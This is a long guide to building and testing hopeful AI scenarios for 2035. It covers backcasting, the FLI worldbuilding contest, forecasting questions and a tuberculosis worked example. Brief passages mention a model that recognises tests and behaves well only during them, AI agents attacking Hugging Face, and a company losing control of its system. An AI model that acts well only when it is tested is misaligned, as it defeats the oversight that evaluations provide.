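Each row looks reasonable when read backward from 2035, but working forward shows that the trial takes too long. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported its main result, on cancers that appeared between screenings, in January 2026. If the regulator wants similar evidence, a trial that opens in 2030 will report in late 2034, too late for approval in 2033.

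The author can fix this by having the three hospitals pool their own scans in 2027 and start a trial of the resulting model in early 2028. Results would come around the end of 2032. The trial no longer depends on the minister's order, but the order still provides scans from the rest of the country, which researchers can use to check whether the model works on other patients.

Working backwards from an event shows what has to happen first, but those steps may not be enough to cause it. The regulator can't approve the model without a trial, but the trial could fail, or the hospitals might not have the money to install an approved model. The author should therefore also read the rows forwards and ask at each one why the people in the next row would act.

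Andy Hines and his colleagues also worked in both directions. They started from scenarios of 2090, worked back to 2060 and then to 2035, and then forecast forwards from 2035 to 2060 to check that the results were plausible. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends a workshop in which participants work backwards from a future they have already described and identify what would help or block it.

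Backcasting also combines well with exploratory scenarios, as Kok and colleagues (2011) show. An author can do a simple version of this by asking whether her first step would still be worth taking if AI progress stalled, or if the other party won the next election. A common file format would help radiologists in both cases, but an order that depends on one minister's promise might not survive the election.

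### The course worksheet for 2035

In 2025 the Foresight Institute launched a free online course on building hopeful futures with AI. Beatrice Erkers's announcement, *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, lists guest lecturers such as the historian and novelist Ada Palmer and RAND's Robert Lempert. In a post on LessWrong, the Foresight Institute recommended the course for outreach and teaching, but said it probably offered no new ideas to readers who already knew the arguments about AI risk.

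Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet* gives every learner the same starting scenario. In it, AI in 2035 is still a tool that humans direct, and it speeds up work in healthcare, energy, materials and space. But automation has badly disrupted office work, policies such as a basic income haven't kept pace, many people have fallen behind, and access to AI's benefits is unequal.

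Learners first write a one-sentence vision and choose a technology. They state what problem the technology solves, who drives its development and what unintended consequences it has. Then they list three to five values and describe a way of governing that supports at least two of them.

In the backcasting assignment, they summarise their 2035 world and write what happened in 2030 and 2033 and what marked success in 2035. They also name an obstacle, other paths their world could have taken and one action someone could take today. In a self-critique, they pick the part of the plan that may be too idealistic and suggest how to make it more realistic. The final summary includes a new or reformed institution, a major crisis and its solution, and a second self-critique of what might be too easy.

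The frame makes it hard to write about a world where everyone has benefited, since learners have to deal with lost work and unequal access from the start. It also lets them skip the problem of controlling AI, because in this frame people already control it. A writer who thinks that problem is the hardest part of the next nine years will need to add it.

The assignment's milestone questions are less demanding than its frame. Although the task is backcasting, the questions go forward from 2030 to 2035 and the action for today comes near the end, so a learner can easily answer them in order and write an ordinary forward story. It is better to answer the question about 2033 before the one about 2030, and to add a milestone for 2028. The questions also don't cover who pays for an event or who opposes it, so "countries adopt a basic income" would be a complete answer for 2030.

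### The contest for worlds in 2045

The Future of Life Institute opened its worldbuilding contest in January 2022. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* sets out premises every entrant had to accept. The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

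Each team submitted a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one figure for every year. The judges would mark down incomplete timelines and disqualify any that covered fewer than ten years. Teams also wrote two short stories about a day in someone's life in 2045, made a picture, video or piece of music, and answered fourteen questions, mostly in under 250 words each.

Entries to the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest had to be both plausible and aspirational. First prize was $20,000, with two second prizes of $10,000 and fifteen smaller ones, and the judges could award up to five more for anything they particularly liked. The institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) explains that prizes increased with team size, so a team of five would get double the standard prize. The institute's *Worldbuilding competition* counts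 144 teams from 44 countries and 20 finalists. The public could comment on the finalists before the institute announced the winners. Wagner recommended some of his rivals' entries in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*.

First prize went to *Bridging Demonstration*. Its creator also published an appendix of doubts, including some grim risks that had seemed irresponsible to discuss in the entry. One of the second prizes went to *Core Central*, by researchers from two Cambridge centres that study existential risk and the future of intelligence. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes their world of AI "Cores", with a new United Nations agency for alignment. The Future of Life Institute thought this world was realistically messy because seven academics had to agree on it as they went along. An author working alone can get some of the same benefit by asking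 a colleague to write one country's part.

The questions covered matters that hopeful writers often leave out. Entrants had to explain how people kept AGI under control and avoided an arms race. They also had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, and say which human rights Americans enjoyed less fully than in 2022. But an entrant could fill much of the timeline with labels such as "X invented", without giving an inventor, motive or budget.

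Several people who commented on the contest's announcement thought the premises contradicted each other. They expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, so a world that still looked familiar after five years seemed impossible. An organiser replied that the aim was to change one thing at a time, and that Metaculus at the time gave about a 20% chance that the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be longer than five years. In the institute's podcast, Aguirre acknowledged the tension and said it was the entrants' job to resolve it.

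Another commenter worried that entrants would reach a good future by playing on "easy mode". If people had been asked in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID-19, he argued, they would have written about a virus that spread slowly and vaccines that worked better than the real ones, and a government that planned around those stories would have chosen bad policies. He suggested that entrants describe a realistic world and then show people improving it, however difficult that is, which amounts to assuming favourable choices rather than favourable facts.

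Entrants knew they had this problem. One finalist returned to the discussion to describe where he had made things too easy for himself. Another entrant told the Future of Life Institute that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it did in their story and for people still to handle it carefully enough. The entrant's best guess was that AGI would come much more slowly.

### A story that runs forwards

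*A History of the Future, 2025–2040* is a long scenario that L Rudolf L published in three parts on his blog, No Set Gauge, in 2025. He starts with the training methods that AI companies were using at the time and guesses what each company does next. Anthropic, for example, concentrates on business customers, so it wins over programmers and large firms but makes little progress with the general public. In 2026 a wave of AI-written software amazes people for a few weeks and then seems normal.

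Coding agents did take over much programming in 2026, though most of the model names in the story are wrong. The main strength of writing forwards is that each move follows from what a company already wants and can do. When an author works backwards from an ending, characters can act because the author needs them to reach the next milestone.

But writing forwards doesn't lead to any particular outcome. By the end of Rudolf's story, competition shapes the world at least as much as people's wishes do, and whatever spreads fastest tends to win. Such a story is useful as a default path, but a writer with a definite goal would have to find the points where someone could have changed course.

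A forward story can also skip a hard step. In Rudolf's version of 2027, researchers know how to train a model either to let people change its goals or to resist. Two readers agreed that this amounts to saying the problem has been solved. One of them pointed out that a model might recognise the tests and behave well only during them. A reader also thought AI progress in the story slowed mysteriously around 2030. Rudolf answered that AI keeps improving, but experiments still take money and time, and by then very little depends on raw intelligence.

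An author can write both the default path, working forwards from today as Rudolf did, and the hopeful path, working backwards from 2035. The points where the two paths differ should match her list of favourable assumptions. If they differ anywhere else, she has made an assumption without noticing it.

### Letting other people play the rivals

In a tabletop exercise, other people make the decisions that a writer working alone would make, such as what the American president offers and how China answers. Each player gets a role, a budget and some private aims. A facilitator describes the situation at the start of 2028, the players write down what they do over the next six months, and the facilitator decides what happens as a result. They repeat this until they reach 2035 or run out of time.

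Suppose the author tests the hospital story this way. The person playing a large software company offers hospitals free storage for their scans in return for exclusive use of them. Half the hospitals accept before the minister issues his order, which would now require breaking their contracts. The author probably wouldn't have thought of this, because she wanted the minister to succeed. She could then have the three hospitals publish a model contract that forbids exclusive deals.

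Players also represent people the author forgot. One reader noticed that Rudolf's scenario doesn't mention nuclear war, and suggested that North Korea or Iran might act before richer countries got too far ahead. Someone playing North Korea would have raised that early on.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*. In Intelligence Rising, a game for exploring AI strategy, teams play governments and companies. Its facilitators had run 43 games by 2024 and found that races between the players were common and destabilising.

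These games are weak evidence of what real governments would do. Players lose nothing if a war starts, and people who come to a game about AI may expect a race. If the software company makes its offer in three out of four games, that doesn't mean a real company has a 75% chance of doing so. An author should treat the offer as an objection that she has to answer in her path.

### What a milestone contains

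A good milestone has a date, an actor, a motive, a mechanism, a cost and a sign that an outsider could observe. The course's starting frame encourages bad milestones such as "By 2030 society has learned to support office workers who lose their jobs to AI." It doesn't say who does what, and no event could prove it wrong.

To repair it, the writer can look for a real example to build on. Since 2022, Sweden has paid mid-career workers up to 80% of their wages, subject to a cap, while they study for up to a year. Unions and employers' organisations had already agreed on the outline of the scheme. Many early applicants waited months for a decision because the student finance agency couldn't handle the demand.

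| Part | Repaired milestone |
|---|---|
| Date | December 2029, in the budget for the following year |
| Actor | The Swedish parliament, on a proposal from the government |
| Motive | Unions want help for members who are losing office work, and the governing parties want to show results before the September 2030 election |
| Mechanism | The study grant expands by 20,000 places a year, and the agency hires case officers six months before applications open |
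| Cost | 5 billion kronor a year, assuming 250,000 kronor for each place |
| Observable sign | The agency's figures for 2031 show at least 20,000 more recipients than in 2029 |

The new version covers one country and one policy, so it claims far less than the original. It also raises questions that were hidden in the original. Parliament has to find the 5 billion kronor, perhaps from a payroll tax that employers will resist. The observable sign shows only that people are studying, so the author needs a later milestone to show whether they find work, such as the share of students with a permanent job two years after they finish.

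The motive is usually the hardest part to fill in. "The government realises that workers need support" describes a change of mind without giving a reason for it. If the author can't find a motive, she should move the event to her list of granted assumptions.

### Faults of plot

A sudden global agreement in a scenario often means the author has run out of time. Real agreements usually start small or take years. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit those chemicals in 1987, and the last countries ratified it in 2009. That was a fairly easy case, since only a few companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes were being developed. A scenario that needs an AI treaty by 2031 should have two or three countries negotiating by about 2028 and show what the others gain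 by joining them.

In many scenarios, a crisis frightens everyone into adopting the policy that the author already supported. But people draw different lessons from real crises. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Amodei called for slower development, while President Trump rejected the idea. The course worksheet makes it more tempting to write a crisis that produces agreement, because it pairs each crisis with a solution. Suppose thieves steal a million scans from the hospitals' pool in 2031. The author wants the government to improve security, but a minister under pressure is more likely to shut the pool down. The author can make the better response believable by having engineers test a safer system in 2029, so that officials have it ready to adopt.

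If nobody loses in the scenario, the author has probably left someone out. The hospital story is bad for private companies that read scans for a fee. They could lobby against the pool, offer lower prices or hire away its best engineers. For every milestone, the author can name one group that is worse off and write down what that group does next. Some of these groups should succeed in what they try.

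The most common gap in these scenarios is between about 2028 and 2034. The writer describes the opening years and 2035 in detail, because she knows the present and has imagined the end, but covers the six years in between with a sentence such as "adoption spread rapidly". The contest's yearly timeline prevents this, although a writer can still fill it with unconnected inventions. It helps to start with events already on the calendar. Americans will elect a president in 2028 and 2032, and most democracies will hold at least one national election between those years.

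In the hospital story, the trial runs through almost all of this period. A new health minister takes office in 2030. She is not bound by her predecessor's promise and wants the trial's money for nurses. By then 60,000 patients have enrolled, and the three hospitals have shown that the model saves radiologists' time, but not yet that it saves lives. She cuts the budget by a third. The hospitals keep the trial going by dropping the two smallest sites, and the result arrives eight months late.

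## Testing whether the scenario is plausible

Dates, motives and budgets make a scenario easier to check and easier to believe, but sometimes less likely to happen. An author therefore needs tests that don't depend on how convincing the story feels.

### Why detail misleads

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it because it sounded more like Linda. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

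Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, were split into two groups. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion could only lower the probability, but it made the average estimate more than three times as high. Each forecaster saw only one version, as the reader of a scenario usually does.

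A motive can have the same effect. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood. Some ranked the statement "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", while others ranked a version that added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. The version with the motive got a slightly better average rank (2.90 against 3.17, where 1 is most likely), even though he could have killed for many other reasons. This is awkward for scenario authors because a good milestone needs a motive.

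The author should include specific details because they give readers something to dispute, but she should separate facts from inventions. A fact that readers didn't know can justifiably raise their estimate of how likely the scenario is. For example, if they learn that Swedish unions and employers already agreed on a study grant, they have a reason to expect parliament to expand it. If the author invents a minister who promises the expansion, the scenario becomes less likely, because parliament could expand the grant without that promise.

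Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he had a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll then had 93 students imagine a good or bad season for a champion college football team. The team belonged to the students' own university, and they knew the exercise was hypothetical, according to Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic*. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the effect didn't appear in their predictions of the team's record. An author who spends months imagining one future has far more exposure to it than these students did, so her own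 estimate of its odds may be the least reliable.

There is some evidence that people can avoid these errors. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) reports a repeat of the Linda experiment in which small rewards for correct answers reduced the error. Letting people consult one another reduced it much further, especially in groups of three. Charness, Karni and Levin doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions. But most people read scenarios alone and with no money at stake, so they get neither form of help unless somebody arranges it.

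Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to judge probability. It is easy to picture a plan succeeding through one chain of likely steps, but it can fail in many ways that each look unlikely.

### Multiplying the steps

The simplest correction is to multiply the steps' probabilities. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8^10).

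However, the steps are rarely independent. Suppose a capable government stays in office in half of all possible futures, and each step is then 95% likely. In the other half, each step is 65% likely. Each step still has an average probability of 80%, but the chance that all ten happen rises to about 31%.

| Case | Chance of each step | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 80% | 11% |
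| With the capable government | 95% | 60% |
| Without it | 65% | 1% |
| Average of the two governments | 80% | 31% |
| Independent steps, each with a backup | 96% | 66% |

In this example, nearly all the hope depends on the government. An author who finds a shared cause like this should name it and estimate its odds before working on the details of step seven. Links between steps can also lower the scenario's overall probability. If two projects need the same 200 engineers, the success of one makes the success of the other less likely. To account for both kinds of link, the author can estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, then multiply those probabilities.

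The last row shows why a low probability for one story doesn't mean that good outcomes are unlikely. In that row, each step has a substitute that is also 80% likely to work and succeeds or fails independently. If the minister won't order hospitals to share their scans, for example, the hospitals might agree to do it themselves. The chance that at least one of the two routes works is 96% (1 − 0.2²), so the chance of getting through all ten steps is about 66%. The original story, with no substitutes, still has only an 11% chance.

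Real backups often fail for the same reasons as the original, so 66% is a high estimate. But the difference matters when someone dismisses a scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. AI 2040 gives Plan A low odds, but it also gives some chance of a great future under each of the other plans in its table. A critic should ask for the odds of the outcome as well as the odds of the story, and an author who claims there are other routes should name them.

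### What "plausible" means

In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), Wiek and colleagues call a scenario sufficiently plausible when it has enough evidence behind it to count as "occurrable". They treat this as a different question from whether the scenario is probable, consistent or desirable. An author can apply the idea by grading the evidence for each step:

1. It has happened at the same scale in a similar place.
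2. It has happened on a smaller scale.
3. It has worked in a trial or prototype.
4. It exists only as a calculation or an argument.

Hospitals agreeing on a patient consent form would get the top grade. Chips that let a hostile government verify what a whole data centre is training would get the bottom one. A scenario can include a few bottom-grade steps, but if its outcome depends on five of them, it is possible rather than plausible.

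In *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019), Urueña finds that researchers don't agree on what the word means or how to apply it. He separates two uses that people often mix up: limiting which scenarios a group accepts, and helping people take unfamiliar futures seriously. An author needs the first use when she checks her final draft, but applying it on the first day of a workshop may remove the ideas she most needs.

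Readers also judge plausibility by more than the evidence. *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!* draws on psychology and narrative theory to propose that their judgments depend on the storytelling and structure, the credibility of the sources and methods, and their own worldview and style of thinking. If so, approval from ten readers who share the author's politics is little better evidence of plausibility than approval from one.

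Scenario planners have argued for decades about whether to add probabilities. Shell's planners avoided them in the 1970s and 1980s because assigning them requires a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody can make for a long period. Selin makes a similar case about nanotechnology in *Negotiating Plausibility* (2011), arguing that the past is a poor guide to new technologies and that their social effects are largely unknown. Other planners use methods that require probabilities. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), Ramírez and Selin review the history of both terms and reject the idea that planners must choose between them. They tentatively propose that planners try combining the two.

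An experiment suggests that people think about probability even when nobody mentions it. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated planning exercise about further waves of coronavirus in Britain or the British housing market. They asked some participants for "probable" extreme values of outcomes such as the number of deaths, others for "plausible" extremes and others for "surprising" ones. The "probable" and "plausible" values didn't differ significantly, but the "surprising" values were more extreme.

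An author who calls her scenario plausible without giving odds will probably mislead some readers into thinking she expects it. She would do better to give rough odds for the main steps and note the evidence behind them. An estimate of 80% based on thirty similar projects deserves more trust than one based on a hunch. Shell's objection is still a good reason to leave room for the unexpected, so if an author lists five possible futures, their probabilities should add up to less than 100%.

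### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible scenario in which it makes things better and noting where the scenario becomes hard to write. This can reveal problems in a policy that sounds sensible in the abstract.

Some proposals turn out to have very little content. A scenario writer who starts from a call for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI" still has to decide which countries take part and what they vote on. Other proposals depend on a poor analogy. Retraining helped workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines, but AGI could also learn the jobs that workers retrain for. A policy can also leave out later decisions. The slogan "win the race" doesn't cover what to do after reaching AGI a year before China. The United States could sabotage Chinese projects, offer a licence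 or simply enjoy the growth until China catches up.

The project's most detailed example is about liability. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company doesn't know whether its best system is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but it loses its lead if it stops. A law that makes the company pay for harm does little to resolve that choice. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could prevent some misuse or help as part of a larger package. An author can test a small policy like this by finding a future in which it changes the outcome, then asking how much she had to change her default path to get there.

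The test also changed the project's own scenario, AI 2040. The team initially wanted the United States and China to pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. They then realised that a sturdy deal would need ways of checking compliance that mostly didn't exist, so they added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop them.

The most useful question for finding hidden optimism is "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. An author can ask this at the end of every year in her story. If a country that signed an AI treaty in 2030 could gain by hiding a data centre in 2031, she should either let it try or explain what prevents it.

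A reader objected that this test fails with leaders like Donald Trump, who the reader thinks often act out of ego rather than national interest. The objection is reasonable, because personal insults and domestic quarrels do change policy. The project allows for this by letting an actor miss an opportunity if the scenario gives the reason. The risk is that an optimist will use this exception only to explain good outcomes, when a president who makes an unusually generous offer on a whim could also withdraw it on a whim.

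Authors should then ask what happens if their assumptions are wrong. The project's examples include alignment being much harder than expected, a company head who secretly wants to be a dictator, and slower AI progress that gives China time to build its own chip industry.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is good. The project compares the test to asking a building firm for a blueprint and costs, which lets the client reject bad bids but doesn't oblige anyone to hire the firm. It also warns that readers may argue over minor details and that writing a concrete story can make its author overconfident, as Carroll's results suggest. A policy should therefore work in several scenarios, including some that its author dislikes.

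### Reviewers who want to find faults

Before asking anyone else to read her scenario, an author should check it against what has already happened. The IAMC, a consortium of climate modellers, routinely marks a scenario as inconsistent when its figures for past years don't match the historical record, and it has separate checks for near-term trends. Old scenarios often fail because of events that happened after they were written. An AI scenario written in early 2025 can fail the same check if nobody in it pays for coding agents in 2026.

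The specialists she then consults should include people who expect a step to fail or would lose out if it succeeded. A radiologist who sells scan readings will find problems in the hospital story that an admirer of AI would miss. Paying reviewers and promising to print their objections both help. The AI Futures Project did both when it published Ngo's criticism with AI 2040.

General requests for comments tend to get general answers, so it is better to ask reviewers, "It is 2035 and this step has failed. What happened?" The author could also ask what result would surprise them most, because the word "surprising" drew more extreme answers than "plausible" did.

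Asking each reviewer for two or three possible failures may work better than asking for a dozen. In an experiment that Kitzmann and Mistele describe, people who recalled six occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than people who recalled twelve. Recalling twelve was hard, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as evidence that they were less assertive. A reviewer who struggles to think of twelve ways for a plan to fail could similarly conclude that it is safe.

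The author can also borrow the design of the Istanbul experiment. She gives half her reviewers the outcome and the facts about the present, gives the other half the full scenario, and asks everyone how likely the outcome is. If those who read the scenario give much higher odds, its invented details probably raised their estimates. With ten people in each half, a small gap could easily be due to chance. Afterwards, the reviewers can discuss their estimates in groups of three, since group discussion reduced errors in the Linda experiment.

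### Turning milestones into forecasting questions

Forecasters can estimate how serious the faults that reviewers find are. The Foresight Institute offered its prize money in the Metaculus competition on *AI Pathways* to the eight people who wrote the best comments, so it rewarded reasoning rather than accuracy. The competition ended in November 2025, but its questions remain open to forecasts until 2030. They cover only the first half of scenarios that run to 2035, and most of the benefits come in the second half.

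A crowd's forecasts for individual milestones are also not enough to estimate the odds of the whole scenario. If five milestones each have a 40% chance, the chance of all five could be anywhere from zero to 40%, depending on how they are linked. To estimate it, an author has to ask about combinations, such as the chance that a dividend passes if a public fund already exists.

The number of forecasters matters too. An earlier project by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), also called AI Pathways, asked workshop teams to forecast events related to four scenarios for 2030. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered the average question. The organisers warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

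Many questions that attract forecasters are of little use for judging whether a scenario is on track. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) tested a way to find better ones. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would greatly change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much they would revise their extinction estimate if it did or didn't happen.

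The team ranked questions by their value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her view. In a simplified example, suppose she gives a scenario a 10% chance. One event is 50% likely, and she would move to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't, so the expected change is five percentage points. A second event would move her to 60%, but it is only 1% likely, and she would move to about 9.5% if it didn't happen. The expected change is then only about one point, so asking about the first event is more useful.

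McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 most popular AI questions they had taken from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). One of the best was whether AI systems would by 2030 have shut many people out of ordinary life in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. Popular questions, such as whether a computer would pass a particular Turing test, scored far lower.

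The result is promising, but it comes from eight people who said how they would change their minds, and nobody knows yet whether they will. They also made difficult estimates very quickly. The method took a lot of work, and the team suggests writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Someone writing an optimistic scenario could ask each of five specialists which event before the end of 2028 would most change their estimate of how likely her outcome is. For the hospital story, the number of hospitals that buy AI software is probably a poor choice because it will rise on the default path too. She would learn more from whether a large trial opens by June 2028.

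Asking AI systems to forecast a scenario's milestones is a cheaper first check. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus results and other analyses, places AI forecasters ahead of the general public and close to the Metaculus community, but behind the best humans. An author could get forecasts for fifty milestones from several systems in an afternoon, then ask people about the ones where the forecasts differ. She should be careful with AI forecasts for the 2030s, because nobody has been able to score them over that long a period.

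### Whether detailed scenarios come true

Two AI scenarios have been public long enough to compare with events. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes each year from 2022. According to the *AI 2027* website, he correctly predicted models that reason step by step, broad American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million.

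It also got things wrong. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also imagined the internet dividing into territories with their own censorship and propaganda, including one for the Western left and one for the Western right. Most people would stay inside one of them. This describes China and Russia better than the West.

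*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has a shorter record. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, the scenario had coding agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the leading models scored about 75% in single attempts that August. The scenario has AI outperform the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months, until early 2028.

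These results show that a detailed scenario can be useful for several years, even if its dates are wrong. They are weaker evidence about scenarios in general. People remember "What 2026 Looks Like" because it did well, and nobody has collected the forgotten AI stories from 2021 to see how many failed. The project also graded its own work on *AI 2027*.

This record supports optimistic scenarios less than it supports forecasts of AI capabilities. Most of the successes concern what AI companies would build when they had plenty of money and a clear reason to build it. A hopeful scenario for 2035 usually depends on what parliaments, hospitals and voters do. Its author can build her own record by publishing odds for her first few milestones, along with the odds she would give if nobody acted on her ideas, and scoring both after two years.

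### A checklist for somebody else's scenario

A reader with an hour can start by finding the three or four steps the outcome depends on, and ignore the rest. She should write down her own odds for the outcome before reading the full story. The questions below help her decide whether the story is a good reason to change those odds.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which events does the author want, and which does she expect? | The text uses "will" for both |
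| When did she describe the present, and is the description still right? | The starting point has no date, or events have overtaken it |
| How capable is AI in 2035, and how likely does she think that is? | AI is powerful enough to cure diseases but never causes trouble |
| Who takes each essential step, and what do they gain? | "Society", "governments" or "the world" acts |
| Has anything like each step happened before? | The only evidence is a calculation or an analogy |
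| Which step is slowest, and does it fit before 2035? | Research speeds up, and trials, permits and construction do too without explanation |
| Do several steps depend on one cause, such as a friendly government? | The author treats that cause as background |
| Who loses, and what do they do about it? | Nobody objects, or everyone who objects changes their mind |
| What happens if an essential step fails? | The story has no other route and gives no odds |
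| Which event before the end of 2028 would show that the path is failing? | Every early milestone would happen on the default path anyway |
| Who tried to prove the author wrong? | All the named reviewers share her views or her funder |
| Would the outcome seem as likely without the invented names, scenes and dates? | The reader's odds fall sharply when she removes them |

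## A worked example: tuberculosis and AI audits in 2035

The example scenario below describes a benefit, a large fall in deaths from tuberculosis (TB), and a safeguard, independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. The data up to November 2026 are real, and everything later is fiction. Because the intended readers are officials and funders, each important step has its own odds, which are rough guesses.

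In this 2035 scenario, AI matches most professionals at most office work, while people still run clinics and decide on treatment. That description has perhaps a 50% chance of being right, and the other odds apply only if it is. The TB part would change little if AI turned out weaker, because it relies mainly on software that already exists.

### What the TB target would take

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, wants 95% fewer TB deaths in 2035 than in 2015. Its newest annual report came out on 12 November 2026. *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026) reports that deaths fell from 1.74 million in 2015 to 1.13 million in 2025. That is a fall of 35%, or about 4.2% a year.

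Meeting the target would mean about 87,000 deaths in 2035, so deaths would have to fall by 22.6% a year for ten years. On the scenario's default path, deaths keep falling at the old pace, and about 734,000 people die of TB in 2035, 58% fewer than in 2015.

A year earlier, this calculation would have projected more deaths. Medical Brief gives WHO's previous estimate of 1.23 million deaths in 2024, 29% below 2015. WHO has since lowered that estimate to 1.18 million, or 32% below 2015. About half of the improvement from 29% to 35% comes from revised estimates rather than a year of progress. On the old figures, the same trend would reach only 53% below 2015 by 2035, with about 75,000 more deaths that year.

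Better treatment alone can't meet the target. About 10.6 million people fell ill with TB in 2025, only 0.7% fewer than the year before. At that rate, 9.9 million would fall ill in 2035, and meeting the target would require fewer than one in 100 of them to die, compared with about one in nine now. WHO's *TB research and innovation* (2025) says the target depends on major breakthroughs, such as a new vaccine in widespread use.

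### Finding and treating more patients

Doctors can cure most TB, but health services missed or failed to report 2.2 million of the people who fell ill in 2025, according to Nigerian Tribune's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026). AI software can help find them by checking chest X-rays for signs of TB, so health workers can screen a village without a radiologist. WHO has recommended such software for people aged 15 and over since 2021.

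India has the largest programme, and its health workers carry handheld X-ray machines that can run AI software. Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026) reports that they screened more than 280 million people between December 2024 and March 2026. The campaign recorded over 3.9 million patients, nearly 1.3 million of whom had no symptoms.

These numbers probably overstate what the campaign added. India already recorded about 2.6 million patients a year, or roughly 3.5 million in 16 months, so the campaign may have found only about 400,000 extra patients. The figures also don't show how often AI read the X-rays or how many lives the screening saved. India's TB deaths fell by 38% between 2015 and 2025, to about 263,000. In Hindustan Times' *Only political will and domestic funding can end global TB epidemic* (2026), the TB specialist Urvashi Singh credits several policies, including cash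 for food, care tailored to each patient's condition, and active searches for cases.

Suppose half of the 2.2 million people get no treatment and AI screening reaches a fifth of that half. About half of people with untreated TB die, and treatment might reduce that to 10%, so screening would save roughly 88,000 lives a year (2.2 million × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4). But an X-ray only identifies people who may have TB, and a laboratory then has to confirm it. In 2025 only 59% of newly diagnosed patients worldwide, and 46% in India, had one of the rapid tests that WHO recommends. Screening will save far fewer lives where laboratories have no spare tests.

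Shorter treatment for drug-resistant TB is spreading quickly. Patients used to take medicines for 18 months or more, and many gave up. A six-month course reached 18% of those treated in 2024 and 42% in 2025. However, only 42% of the 370,000 people who developed drug-resistant TB got any treatment, so about 65,000 received the short course.

AI may also help chemists discover new TB drugs, but the scenario doesn't include any lives saved by those drugs, because trials and rollout would probably last beyond 2035.

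### The vaccine trial

The only TB vaccine in use today, BCG, protects infants but gives adults little protection against TB of the lungs. The leading candidate for adults is M72/AS01E. In an earlier trial with 3,575 participants, 13 vaccine recipients developed TB of the lungs, compared with 26 people in the control group, according to Fierce Biotech's *GSK tuberculosis vaccine maintains efficacy out to 3 years*. That suggests about 50% protection, but with so few cases the uncertainty range was about 2% to 74%.

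A much larger trial started in March 2024, with 20,000 people at 54 sites in Indonesia, Kenya, Malawi, South Africa and Zambia. Gates MRI, the non-profit institute that runs the trial, expects results in late 2028 and the first applications to regulators in 2029 (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

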